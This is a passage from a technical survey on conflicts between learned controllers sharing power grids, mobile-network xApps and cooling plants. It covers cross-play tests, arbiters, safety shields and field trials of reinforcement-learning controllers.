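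Rewards can also fall between fully shared and fully individual. *Renewable energy integration and microgrid energy trading using multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2021) examines how to reward several batteries that serve one small grid. Rewarding every battery for total savings obscures what each one contributed, but a battery rewarded only for its own savings may ignore the others. The paper instead rewards each battery for its marginal contribution, which is the difference it makes to total savings.

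The transmission-grid benchmark could be used for the missing test. In the redispatch task, researchers could base each local agent's reward on the average loading of lines in its own zone instead of all lines. They could use the same zonal reward in the topology task, where freeing capacity locally often overloads lines elsewhere. An action that now lowers an agent's reward could then raise it. Marchesini and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.99, which, with five-minute steps, is high enough for agents to value the delayed benefits of disrupting a neighbour.

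Grid2Op has a rough equivalent of removal from play, since it disconnects a line that stays overloaded for too long. In the version that de Mol and colleagues used, the line must stay out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. But unmet demand anywhere ends the episode for every agent, so an agent that blacked out a neighbouring zone would also lose its own future rewards. On a real grid, one area can lose supply while others keep running. A useful test of aggression would have to allow that. It would also need a detailed model of protection systems, which Grid2Op lacks, to show whether one controller could cause a relay to disconnect another's equipment.

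## Experiments with agents that were not trained together

The Gathering agents and most of the simulated grid controllers were trained together, but controllers from different manufacturers usually first interact after they are deployed. Whether the gridworld results apply to those controllers depends on how much of an agent's learned behavior is specific to its training partner.

### Habits fitted to a partner

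Agents that train together can come to rely on each other's habits. Suppose the two depots sharing a 100 kW transformer can each request either 80 or 20 kW at every step, so they do best by taking turns requesting 80 kW. One pair of controllers might learn to give the first depot its turn on odd-numbered steps, and another pair on even-numbered steps. Either habit gives each depot 50 kW on average.

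If the first depot's controller from one pair runs with the second depot's controller from the other pair, both request 80 kW on half the steps, and the limiter and its 10% loss leave each with 45 kW. On the other half, both request 20 kW. Each depot's average falls 35%, to 32.5 kW, although neither controller requests more power than before.

Researchers use cross-play to test whether agents' policies depend on habits that only their original partners share. They train several pairs separately, swap partners between the pairs, and compare the new scores with the old ones. A large drop means that the policies do depend on such habits. To study aggression, researchers also have to count attacks and record each agent's score separately, because the total can fall when agents coordinate poorly or when one exploits another.

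Melting Pot, a collection of games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, turned tests with unfamiliar partners into a standard benchmark. Researchers train a group of agents on a game, then mix some of them with background agents that were not part of their training. The agents under test are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Their score is their own average reward, which can be high because they cooperated well with the background agents or because they exploited them. Melting Pot therefore measures how well behaviour generalises, but its main score does not measure aggression.

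The matches behind Gathering's payoff tables are a partial test, because they paired policies trained under different conditions. Where the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, an aggressive policy earned more than a peaceful one against an unfamiliar peaceful opponent. The beam works on any agent in view, so using it requires little information about a particular opponent. This kind of aggression can therefore carry over to a new partner, unlike the depots' habit of taking turns.

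### Control applications on a mobile network

Mobile networks are the closest engineering case. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of equipment vendors, network operators and researchers, writes open standards for the radio access network, the base stations that connect phones to the rest of the system. The standards let an operator run control applications from several vendors on one shared controller. Applications that act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second are called xApps.

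Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) explain in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* that the O-RAN specifications do not permit untrained xApps. Each model must go through offline training and validation before it enters the catalogue, and Cinemre et al. assume that nobody modifies it after that. Such an xApp is a frozen policy, and its vendor may not know which other xApps it will run beside.

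The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. An energy-saving xApp and a handover xApp, which manages the transfer of phones from one cell to the next, can illustrate them:

1. In a direct conflict, both xApps set the same parameter. In a simulation from *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), the energy-saving xApp set a transmitter to 3 dBm, or about 2 milliwatts. The handover xApp then set it to 50 dBm, or 100 watts.
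2. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same measure of performance. The energy-saving xApp lowers the transmit power, while the handover xApp changes how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal must be before a phone switches. Both changes affect the number of dropped calls.
3. In an implicit conflict, the link is hidden. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, give the example of an xApp that relieves a busy cell by handing phones over to its neighbours. The energy-saving xApp, which has no information about this, cuts the neighbours' power, so the phones get a weak signal and more handovers fail.

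Researchers disagree about the line between the last two. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whether anyone can observe the dependence. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an implicit conflict as one in which the xApps pursue different measures and one xApp's parameter influences the other's. The practical difference is between direct conflicts and the rest, because an operator can find a direct conflict by listing which parameters each xApp controls but needs measurements or a model to find the others.

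### What the conflicts cost

Brach del Prever and colleagues ran an xApp that maximises throughput together with one that saves energy, on an emulator that reproduces radio conditions in Rome. Both xApps allocated resource blocks, the units of spectrum that a base station assigns to its users. Alone, the throughput xApp delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy-saving xApp used only about 5 of the 50 blocks. Together, they delivered about half that throughput and used more blocks than the energy-saving xApp did alone, so each did worse at its own objective.

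Neither xApp had learned anything, although this looks like the mutual loss in a social dilemma. Every 250 milliseconds, each drew a new allocation at random around an average that the researchers had set. The allocation swung back and forth because each xApp kept overwriting the other, and the swings were larger when the two averages were further apart. In another comparison, throughput for one class of users fell by 32% with the same two xApps, and by 16% when one of them ran beside an xApp with a similar average. Other users sometimes gained. In the 16% case, the queue of time-critical data shrank by 84%.

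Even a small disagreement can cause instability. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested two xApps over a real radio link with three phones. Every ten seconds, both xApps divided a cell's resource blocks between priority users and regular users. The first accounted for the number of phones in each group, and the second always split the blocks evenly. With one phone in each group, both formulas gave the same split. When a second priority phone connected, the first formula gave priority users 58% of the blocks and the second still gave them 50%. The average standard deviation of download speeds was then 2.96 megabits per second, compared with 0.65 when the controller always rejected the second xApp's decisions. Mean speeds were similar, at 14.2 and 15.1 megabits per second.

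One xApp can also dominate another just by acting more often. In a direct conflict, the latest command stays in force until the next one arrives. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use this to predict the combined behaviour of several xApps from recordings of each one alone. If xApp i acts every τᵢ seconds, its recorded behaviour gets the weight

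wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ (1/τⱼ)

where the sum is over all the xApps. An xApp that acts every 2 seconds therefore has five sixths of the influence when its rival acts every 10 seconds. If they act equally often but one always issues its command just after the other, the later one prevails almost completely.

The predictions were close for throughput and less accurate for resource blocks, especially when the energy-saving xApp was the faster one. Brach del Prever and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to that xApp's design, which changes the allocation in small steps and guarantees enough blocks to meet requests. A gap between predicted and actual behaviour therefore does not by itself show that one xApp is responding strategically to another.

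None of these experiments involves two learned policies, but the study by Cinemre and colleagues does. It comes closest to testing what happens when separately trained controllers first run together. One xApp learned to set transmit power with the resource blocks divided equally, and the other learned to assign resource blocks with the power divided equally. Both were trained to maximise the total data transmitted by four radio units to 16 users.

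Running both xApps at once reduced performance in every scenario. The loss was 5% when traffic was light and users moved slowly, and 16% when traffic was heavy and users moved fast. The power xApp sometimes gave power to a block that no user had, and the other xApp sometimes gave many blocks to a user with little power. Losses rose with demand, consistent with prediction 1, but the cause cannot be aggression, because neither xApp could gain from the other's failure. User speed rose with traffic, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scarcity.

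It is not a full cross-play test either, because it has no pair that trained together for comparison. Earlier work on team learning, in which a power xApp and a resource-block xApp shared their intended actions, partly fills this gap. The two xApps achieved higher throughput and lost fewer packets than agents operating independently, according to the survey of remedies in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026).

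### Priorities, schedules and settlements

Operators can avoid some conflicts by not running certain xApps together. *PACIFISTA* scores each pair from 0 to 1 by how differently the two perform when tested alone, and the operator sets the highest score it will accept. One of the five random xApps could run beside only one of the others with a limit of 0.25 and beside three with a limit of 0.5, but the higher limit allowed larger losses.

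A priority rule lets both xApps run but rejects one xApp's decision when they disagree. This steadied the phones' connections in the test by Sultana and colleagues, but the operator has to choose the right xApp to prioritize. *ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) simulated a handover xApp and a load-balancing xApp. It counted failed links, blocked calls and phones bouncing between cells, and expressed each method's total as a percentage of the best method's total in the same run. The paper's own method, also called ACCoRD, is a neural network that learns whether to accept, adjust or reject each decision.

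| Method | 57 devices | 76 devices | 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCoRD | 104.1 | 101.4 | 101.6 |
| Handover xApp has priority | 102.5 | 104.2 | 105.6 |
| No mitigation | 106.3 | 107.1 | 108.3 |
| Load-balancing xApp has priority | 116.0 | 113.2 | 111.9 |

Giving priority to the wrong xApp was worse than doing nothing. The learned arbiter did best on the two busier networks, but in one run that Adamczyk and Kliks examined, much of its success came from leaving the network alone, as it rejected every conflicting decision in nearly 64% of conflicts. The differences were also modest, so not every conflict is as severe as the one that halved throughput in *PACIFISTA*.

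Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler to decide once a second which of their two xApps should be active, based on traffic and user speed. It did better than running both all the time but worse than running either one alone. It beat every other arrangement only when it could also replace a learned xApp with an equal split.

Game-theoretic methods look for a compromise value. The best-known one for xApps, QACM, builds on Nash's social welfare function, which multiplies the parties' utilities so that a very bad result for one party greatly lowers the whole score. QACM adds a minimum service level for each xApp. The controller calculates the compromise without any bargaining between the xApps. In the transmit-power conflict between energy saving and handover, QACM achieved the highest energy efficiency of five methods and was also best at limiting handovers. In a simulation of central Dublin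 by Wadud and colleagues, it restored both throughput and energy efficiency to their required levels after the energy-saving xApp had cut the power too far.

Calculating a fair compromise requires knowing how each parameter affects each measure. Sharma and colleagues object that the game-theoretic methods assume these relationships are known in advance and give them a simple bell-curve shape, which real networks may not have. A digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real network, can estimate the relationships, but its predictions may become inaccurate. Almohammedi and colleagues built an arbiter that blends an energy-saving request with a coverage request and keeps checking the twin's predictions against results. When the error grows too large, the arbiter returns to the best setting found so far on the live network. With the twin off by 10 decibels, this reduced the gap between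 the arbiter's result and the best achievable one from 11.19 to 0.55 on the paper's scale.

### xTRUCE and language-model xApps

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an arbiter for xApps that may be wrong or unreliable, including ones that run on language models. An xApp can only submit a target, such as a data rate for certain users, and the arbiter chooses what action to take on the network.

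The arbiter treats physical limits and the operator's rules as fixed and relaxes only the xApps' targets. It first reduces the shortfall on the most important targets as far as possible, then does the same for each lower priority class without increasing the shortfalls it has already reduced. It then picks an action that also respects softer preferences and avoids abrupt changes. If the calculation takes too long, it uses a fallback action that it has already checked. Each xApp receives a certificate that states how far its target was missed and which limit caused the miss.

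In simulation, Xia and colleagues corrupted the xApps' targets to imitate a language model's errors. xTRUCE never broke a physical limit or let a protected user fall below the guaranteed data rate. A simpler method that scaled commands down to fit the physical limits left at least one protected user below the guarantee 65 to 92% of the time. On a real radio link with four devices, about 11% of xTRUCE's calculations finished late, and the fallback took over each time. That test used scripted xApps and controlled only the resource blocks.

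In a separate simulation with language models, ChatGPT-5.6 ran an xApp that requested data rates, and Claude Sonnet 5 ran one that set energy caps. Each started with an impossible target and could revise it over 16 rounds. With certificates, the ChatGPT xApp reached a feasible target after one round and the Claude xApp within three. The table shows the average share of rounds in which the target was still unmet.

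| Feedback | ChatGPT-5.6, data rate | Claude Sonnet 5, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether the target was met | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

Better information therefore helped agents settle on compatible targets without joint training. But the experiment rewarded them for finding a feasible target, not for getting more than a rival.

xTRUCE's formula leaves room for such rivalry. Within a priority class, the arbiter minimises the sum of squared shortfalls. Suppose that two xApps of equal weight share a cell that can deliver 100 megabits per second. If both request 50, both get 50. If one requests 80, the total shortfall is 30, and the arbiter divides it equally, so the xApps get 65 and 35. The exaggerated request gains 15, more than the 11.5 it would gain at the depots under the pro rata rule before any loss. Priority classes protect more important users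 from this, but xApps in the same class have a reason to overstate their needs, and one that learned from the arbiter's responses could discover it.

### Does independence prevent learned aggression?

A frozen controller that has never interacted with its neighbour cannot have learned that neighbour's particular weaknesses. This protects against strategies that depend on predicting one opponent. The two xApps that Cinemre and colleagues trained had no rival to exploit.

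A vendor that expects competition, however, might train its controller against copies of itself or simulated rivals, and the policy could then learn tactics that work against any opponent, like the beam in Gathering. On a mobile network, sending commands frequently could be one such tactic. In the experiments by Brach del Prever and colleagues, people set how often each xApp acted. If an xApp could choose its own rate and its reward covered only its own users, it might learn to override any slower xApp, whoever built it, by acting more often. A cross-play experiment could test this by training several such xApps separately and checking whether they raise their rates when run together. None of the studies here did so.

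Controllers trained separately also cannot learn together to take turns or leave each other room, so they need another way to coordinate. The losses of 5 to 16% show that coordination can fail even when both controllers have the same objective.

Joint training could restore those habits, but Sharma and colleagues object that it requires competing vendors to cooperate, which may be unrealistic in commercial networks. Cinemre and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which xApps will run together, so those trained as a team may never be deployed together. Team learning also removes greed by giving the xApps a common goal, whereas joint training in which each xApp pursued its own vendor's goal would recreate the conditions in Gathering.

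Separate ownership does not guarantee independence either, since competitors may use the same bidding software. Controllers that start out independent may also adapt to each other over time. Developers of rival congestion-control algorithms, which set how fast computers send data over the internet, can observe how their algorithms perform against one another and revise them. Similarly, if a vendor periodically retrains an xApp on data from a live network, that data will include the effects of neighbouring controllers. After two vendors have each done this several times, their controllers will have adapted to each other even though the vendors never agreed to train them together.

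## Tests of safety limits on learned controllers

A network operator may have no say in how vendors train their controllers, but it can limit what those controllers do. If the limits made it impossible for a controller to harm its neighbours, it would matter much less whether its policy had learned to attack. Whether limits can prevent this harm depends on their type and on whether they apply to each controller separately or to all of them together.

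### Caps, shields and protection systems

A fixed cap limits one device's actions regardless of the state of the network. For example, a charger may never be allowed to draw more than its rated current. A shield checks the predicted effect of an action before the equipment carries it out, so it might allow a request for 80 kW at night but block the same request in the evening. A protection system acts after a measured quantity has left its safe range. Grid2Op includes a simple version that automatically disconnects overloaded power lines. In the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, it disconnects a line after an overload lasting more than three consecutive steps (15 minutes).

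Engineers can also penalise violations during training, which discourages unsafe actions but does not block them. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), a method with a safety layer had no voltage violations during training. Two methods that relied on penalties had many at first and took about 500 episodes to reduce them.

Limiting the current of each device can still leave shared equipment overloaded. Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026), in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, simulated a district with 600 charging ports and 122 substations. The hardware enforced the current limits of every charger and station, but not the limits of the transformers. Under a standard charging rule that ignores transformers, overloads occurred on 77% of simulated days. A learned policy, trained with a penalty that was adjusted according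 to the measured overload, cut this to 0.4%. One operator ran all the ports, so competition did not cause the overloads.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted an existing idea for checking software as it runs to programs that learn. Their shield can sit between the policy and the equipment:

1. The policy proposes an action.
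2. The shield uses a model of the system to check where the action could lead.
3. If the action is safe, it goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, the shield replaces it with a safe one.

Alternatively, the shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In both versions, the shield should forbid an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

A shield also has to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge. They therefore compute the shield by solving a game against the environment, and rule out any state from which the environment could force a violation.

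On a shared network, a controller's environment includes its neighbours. Suppose one of the two depots on the 100 kW transformer had a shield that guaranteed safety whatever the other depot did. The neighbour might request 80 kW at any time, so the shield could never allow more than 20 kW. If the engineers instead assumed the neighbour would never request more than 50 kW, the shield could allow 50 kW, but the guarantee would fail if it did.

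### A shielded grid controller

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests a shield on a single controller in Grid2Op. The shield simulates the next step for each proposed action and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit. According to the main text, the shield replaces a rejected action with the closest safe one, but according to the appendix, it replaces it with doing nothing.

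The hardest test began each episode by disconnecting a line on the 14-substation grid. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The "two-level" controller in the table has the shield beneath a high-level policy that chooses among a few simple changes to the grid's connections.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
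| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still above the limit. A shield cannot undo an outage by rejecting actions, and after some outages every available action may leave a line overloaded. This shield also checks only one step ahead, so it can miss an overload that develops later.

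The results are weaker evidence for shielding than they seem, because the paper does not report how long the grid would have survived with no action. According to the appendix, the controller could only disconnect one line or do nothing. Two hundred steps cover less than 17 hours at Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step. In the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, a 14-substation grid with no disconnection at the start ran for about five days with no action. Some of the shield's benefit may therefore have come from stopping a poor policy from disconnecting lines. On a 118-bus grid, the ordinary policy kept the grid running for all 200 steps without a shield, with a peak loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the full system.

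### Several controllers under one limit

When a system has several controllers, actions that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compared one central shield that checks all agents' actions together with several "factored" shields that each cover part of the system. Both kept agents safe during learning without making their policies worse, and factored shields worked better with large numbers of agents. A later variant merges the shields of agents that come close to one another. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that this variant checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

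Engineers can also split a central shield into one shield per agent. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this preserves the safety guarantee even if the agents cannot communicate. At the depots, however, the guarantee would hold only if the largest requests that the two shields allow add up to no more than 100 kW. Each depot would then have a fixed cap, and someone would have to decide whether to set the caps at 50 kW each, 80 and 20, or some other split.

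The largest of these tests is in *HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026), which simulates electric vehicles on five versions of an Australian urban electricity network, with 200 to 3,218 vehicles. Every hour, a learned policy proposes how much each vehicle should charge or discharge. A filter predicts the resulting voltages and adjusts the proposals if any voltage would leave the safe range. A learned model sets how large the adjustments can be, and a physical model sets their direction.

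The filter reduced the share of voltage readings outside the safe range from 3.9–7.7%, depending on the network, to 0.5–3.4%. Wang and colleagues say some violations remain because the filter can change each proposal only by a limited amount and stops after ten rounds of approximate correction. A separate rule that makes sure vehicles are charged before they leave can then reverse the correction. The agents in this test cooperate, so the test does not show how the filter would affect rivals.

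### What each limit does to the depots' dilemma

With a 10% loss from overloading, each depot does better by requesting 80 kW whatever its neighbour does. Capping each depot at 50 kW removes that option, along with the greed and fear that motivate it. Limiting the total to 100 kW leaves the option and both motives in place, because that limit makes power scarce. If the transformer could carry 160 kW, neither depot's request would affect the other.

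The cap could be somewhat looser and still remove greed. If a depot requests x kW and its neighbour requests 50 kW, the depot receives 90x/(x + 50) kW after the limiter and the loss, which is more than 50 kW only if x is above 62.5. With a 60 kW cap, a depot therefore gains nothing by exploiting a neighbour that requests 50 kW, but it still does better by requesting 60 kW if it expects its neighbour to request 60 kW too.

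Unlike the limiter, a shield on the total reduces the requests before any power flows, which prevents the loss. The table assumes that the shield minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the requests, as the filter in *HetGPS* does. R, T, P and S are the same payoffs as before, with a 50 kW request as cooperation and a larger one as defection.

| Limit | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
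| 50 kW cap on each depot | 50 | not possible | not possible | not possible | No choice left |
| 60 kW cap on each depot, limiter with 10% loss | 50 | 49.1 | 45 | 40.9 | Stag Hunt |
| Shield on the total, smallest change | 50 | 65 | 50 | 35 | No dilemma (R = P) |

The shield removes the waste and therefore the dilemma, but it increases the gain from over-requesting. It divides the capacity as the xTRUCE arbiter would between two equal xApps, so a controller that over-requests against a restrained neighbour gains 15 kW, compared with 5.4 kW under the limiter. A shield that changes each proposal less gives a greater advantage to whichever controller requested more.

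The order of the checks matters too. If the shield checks one request at a time, the first depot to make a request can get its full 80 kW. The shield then has to block its neighbour's request for 50 kW. The neighbour gets 20 kW if the shield replaces that request with the closest safe action, and may get nothing if the shield replaces it with doing nothing.

Fixed caps can waste capacity and still allow overloads. A depot capped at 50 kW cannot use its neighbour's share when the neighbour has no vehicles to charge. Household demand on the same transformer also varies during the day, and if it leaves only 90 kW for the depots, two of them charging at their 50 kW caps will overload the transformer.

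Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a limit, called a shield, that removes the uncooperative action. In a repeated Stag Hunt, two agents without shields learned to hunt hares separately and earned about 2 per step. When shields ruled out hunting hares, both hunted the stag and earned 5. These shields enforced cooperation, which goes well beyond keeping equipment within its physical limits. To get the same effect, an operator would have to know in advance which actions are uncooperative.

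### What aggression is left

The closest equivalent to Gathering's beam is pushing the voltage far enough for a relay to disconnect a neighbour. A shield can prevent this if it monitors and accurately predicts the voltage at the neighbour's connection point, but it may not catch every case, since some violations remained in *HetGPS*.

Safety limits do not prevent a controller from taking a larger share of capacity while staying within them. A shield could even help it shut out a rival. If one controller uses all the safe capacity, the shield will reject any action its neighbour tries, even though the first controller has broken no limit. This follows from how shields work, but the power-network tests above do not show whether a controller would learn to do it, because none of them gave controllers competing rewards.

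A shield can record every action it blocks, including actions that would have cut off a neighbour. Researchers could count those actions to measure attempted aggression, much like counting beam shots in Gathering. The total number of blocked actions would not be enough, because the ordinary grid policy had 23.6 actions blocked per episode even without a rival.

### Can a rival exploit a controller that always yields?

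Suppose only one depot has a shield, which reduces that depot's own request whenever the total would exceed 100 kW. If the neighbour requests 80 kW, the shield cuts the first depot's request to 20 kW. This prevents an overload, so the neighbour receives the full 80 kW instead of the 55.4 kW that the limiter would have left it. The first depot can also no longer retaliate by over-requesting, so even a longer horizon gives the neighbour no reason to limit its requests.

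Experiments with people support this argument. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people drove a virtual car across a one-lane bridge 20 times while a self-driving car approached from the other side, and they earned more by crossing faster. In one group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision, even when it had the right of way. About 85% of people forced it back at least once, and those who discovered they could do this tended to do it at every opportunity.

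In the other group, the self-driving car retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge long enough to limit the person's payment to 2 cents out of a possible 13. Most people stopped after a few rounds. The car did this without crashing into them, so a controller can be safe without always giving way. A shield that blocks only dangerous actions would allow this kind of response.

In the extreme case, called the freezing robot problem, a vehicle makes no progress because pedestrians have learned that it will always stop. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a remedy with 27 pedestrians and a real, very slow vehicle that slowed down only some of the time. The pedestrians went first in 57% of conflicts. The trial had no vehicle that always yielded, so it did not test the freezing robot problem. But a person on board made three emergency stops,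 and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing this safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it.

The evidence is weaker when the rivals are machines. Chatterji and Acar also studied a five-player game in which each player can contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. Some players had shields that made them always contribute. A player that does not contribute always ends up ahead of one that does. If three of the five contribute 1 each and the multiplier is 2.5, everyone receives 1.5, but the two that did not contribute also keep their 1. Chatterji and Acar report results only for the whole group, so their study does not show how far the shielded players fell behind the others. Having more shielded players generally made the group more cooperative, especially when all players shared one network, which controllers from competing vendors would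 not do.

The closest test is a contest between simulated four-legged robots. In the main game in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues trained robots with four standard methods for safe learning, then tested each with and without a safety filter. They also trained robots with the filter in place from the start of contest training.

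Adding the filter only after training made robots safer but left them easy to beat. Against each of the eight standard versions, filtered or not, the strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 54 to 75 percentage points. Against robots trained with the filter, the margin was 11 points, even though some opponents had no filter. A controller that has learned to compete under a filter can therefore always obey it without being easy to beat.

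The standard robots were already easy to beat without a filter, so these figures do not show that adding one caused the weakness. A second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends, gives some evidence that a filter can weaken robots. Adding the filter in that game lowered the win rates of three of the four standard methods by 10 to 22 points, although results varied widely between training runs.

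The robots' rules also discourage recklessness more than a shared network would. A robot that causes a collision loses the game, whereas an overload at the depots harms both sides, and a shield on one side may protect the other from any harm.

No published experiment appears to show one infrastructure controller learning to exploit another's shield, so for power networks the claim rests on reasoning alone. Researchers could test it by training two depot controllers with separate rewards, first with no shields, then with a shield on one, and finally with shields on both. If the claim is right, the unshielded controller's share should rise when only its neighbour has a shield. Researchers should also let the shielded controller train with its shield on, since doing so changed the outcome for the robots.

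## Records of learning controllers in operation

Whether a controller could learn to displace a rival in operation depends on what its reward measures and whether its policy still changes after deployment. Engineers have published both details for several cooling systems and for grid-control software in eastern China. In most cases a single learned controller ran one owner's equipment, and the records contain no contest between two learning controllers.

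### The cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane

The fullest record comes from two sites where a learned controller ran the chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials that DeepMind and Google ran there with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings at a university, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

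The controller's reward was the negative of the energy that the whole plant used in each five-minute step. At every step, it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, a flow rate and the number of pumps running. It chose them by search:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits on its actions.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted how far the measurements covered by 24 further constraints would rise or fall.
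3. It discarded any combination whose predicted measurements, plus a margin, broke a constraint. The margin was the standard deviation of the ten predictions, so it was widest where the networks disagreed.
4. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement.

The controller explored in 5% of steps. In those steps, it rated a combination of settings higher when the networks disagreed about it, which produced data on promising settings whose results the networks could not yet predict well.

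The controller's look-ahead was fifteen minutes, or three steps, all weighted equally. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed look-ahead over a discount factor partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. If displacing a rival took an hour to produce a benefit, that benefit would not have counted in the controller's decisions. Engineers' rules decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could start or stop at most once every two hours, which was longer than the networks' look-ahead.

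The building management system checked every action and could change it. An operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over. The plant went back to its standard rules if the controller broke a constraint by too much or found no acceptable action, and a person then had to flip the switch again.

To measure savings, the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less in hot weather and at high load, probably because a controller has few choices when equipment is running near its maximum. Controllers sharing a plant might therefore have fewer ways to compete when cooling capacity is scarce, even if they have more reason to.

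Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which used more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers. The controller had a reason to do this because its reward covered the whole plant. If separate controllers had run the towers and the chillers, each rewarded only for saving its own energy, the tower controller would have had a reason to do less, even though the chillers would then have used more.

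### Learning from the plant's own data

Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day. They had about ten times as much data from Trane's rules as from the learned controller, but they left out the data from the rules because its actions seldom varied. Networks trained on that data often predicted energy use from the weather and the load, without using the actions.

The controller also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller set that chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F in the main pipe. Nobody had programmed this correction. The networks learned it from a stable pattern in the data, and they could learn a pattern caused by a neighbouring controller in the same way.

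Before using a new version, the engineers ran several dozen tests of whether its predictions made physical sense, such as whether it predicted that running too many chillers at low load would waste energy. Similar tests could check how a new version responds to a neighbour, for example by changing the neighbour's demand in the input and seeing which action the controller selects.

### Offline learning in a production data centre

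Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on logged data and then ran it for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. It set the fan speed and water valve of the units that blow cold air into two server rooms. Its reward was

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)) − β₃ Σ v − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − λ))

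Here f is a unit's fan speed, cubed because fan power rises with the cube of speed, and v is its valve opening. T is the temperature at a sensor in front of the servers and L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, with limits ρ and λ. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β values weight the terms. This reward includes temperature, whereas Luo and colleagues treated it as a constraint.

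The operator at first let the policy run only four of the room's 11 cooling units, while conventional controllers ran the other seven. A selfish controller could have slowed its own fans and left the other units to do more of the cooling. If this happened, the other units' extra energy use was smaller than the policy's savings, because cooling energy for the whole room, relative to server energy, still fell by at least 14%. The saving reached 21% when the policy ran every unit, and temperatures stayed within their limits.

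These percentages leave out the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves slightly wider, which can make the chillers use more energy. The third penalty in the reward discourages this, with a strength set by the engineers' choice of β₃. If another company had owned the chillers, part of the saving might have come at that company's expense.

### Voltage control in eastern China

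The closest grid example is a software prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu province's power company. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, the prototype exchanges data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes, and engineers train it offline and periodically online.

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes the same approach more fully, in a provincial control centre in East China. The reward penalises overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, and one version also penalises transmission losses. A power-flow solver checks each action before anyone carries it out. The researchers trained the voltage policy on about 6,000 recorded grid states and tested it on about 3,000 others. It corrected every voltage violation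 in at most two rounds of action, and the version that also targeted losses cut them by about 1% on average. These figures come from calculations on recorded states, so they are weaker evidence about live operation than the energy measurements from the cooling trials.

The software worked on top of an automatic voltage control system that already ran around the clock, so its training data came from a grid that another controller was regulating. Any change to that controller would alter the data for the next update. The paper recommends updating the policy daily.

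### Obstacles in the field

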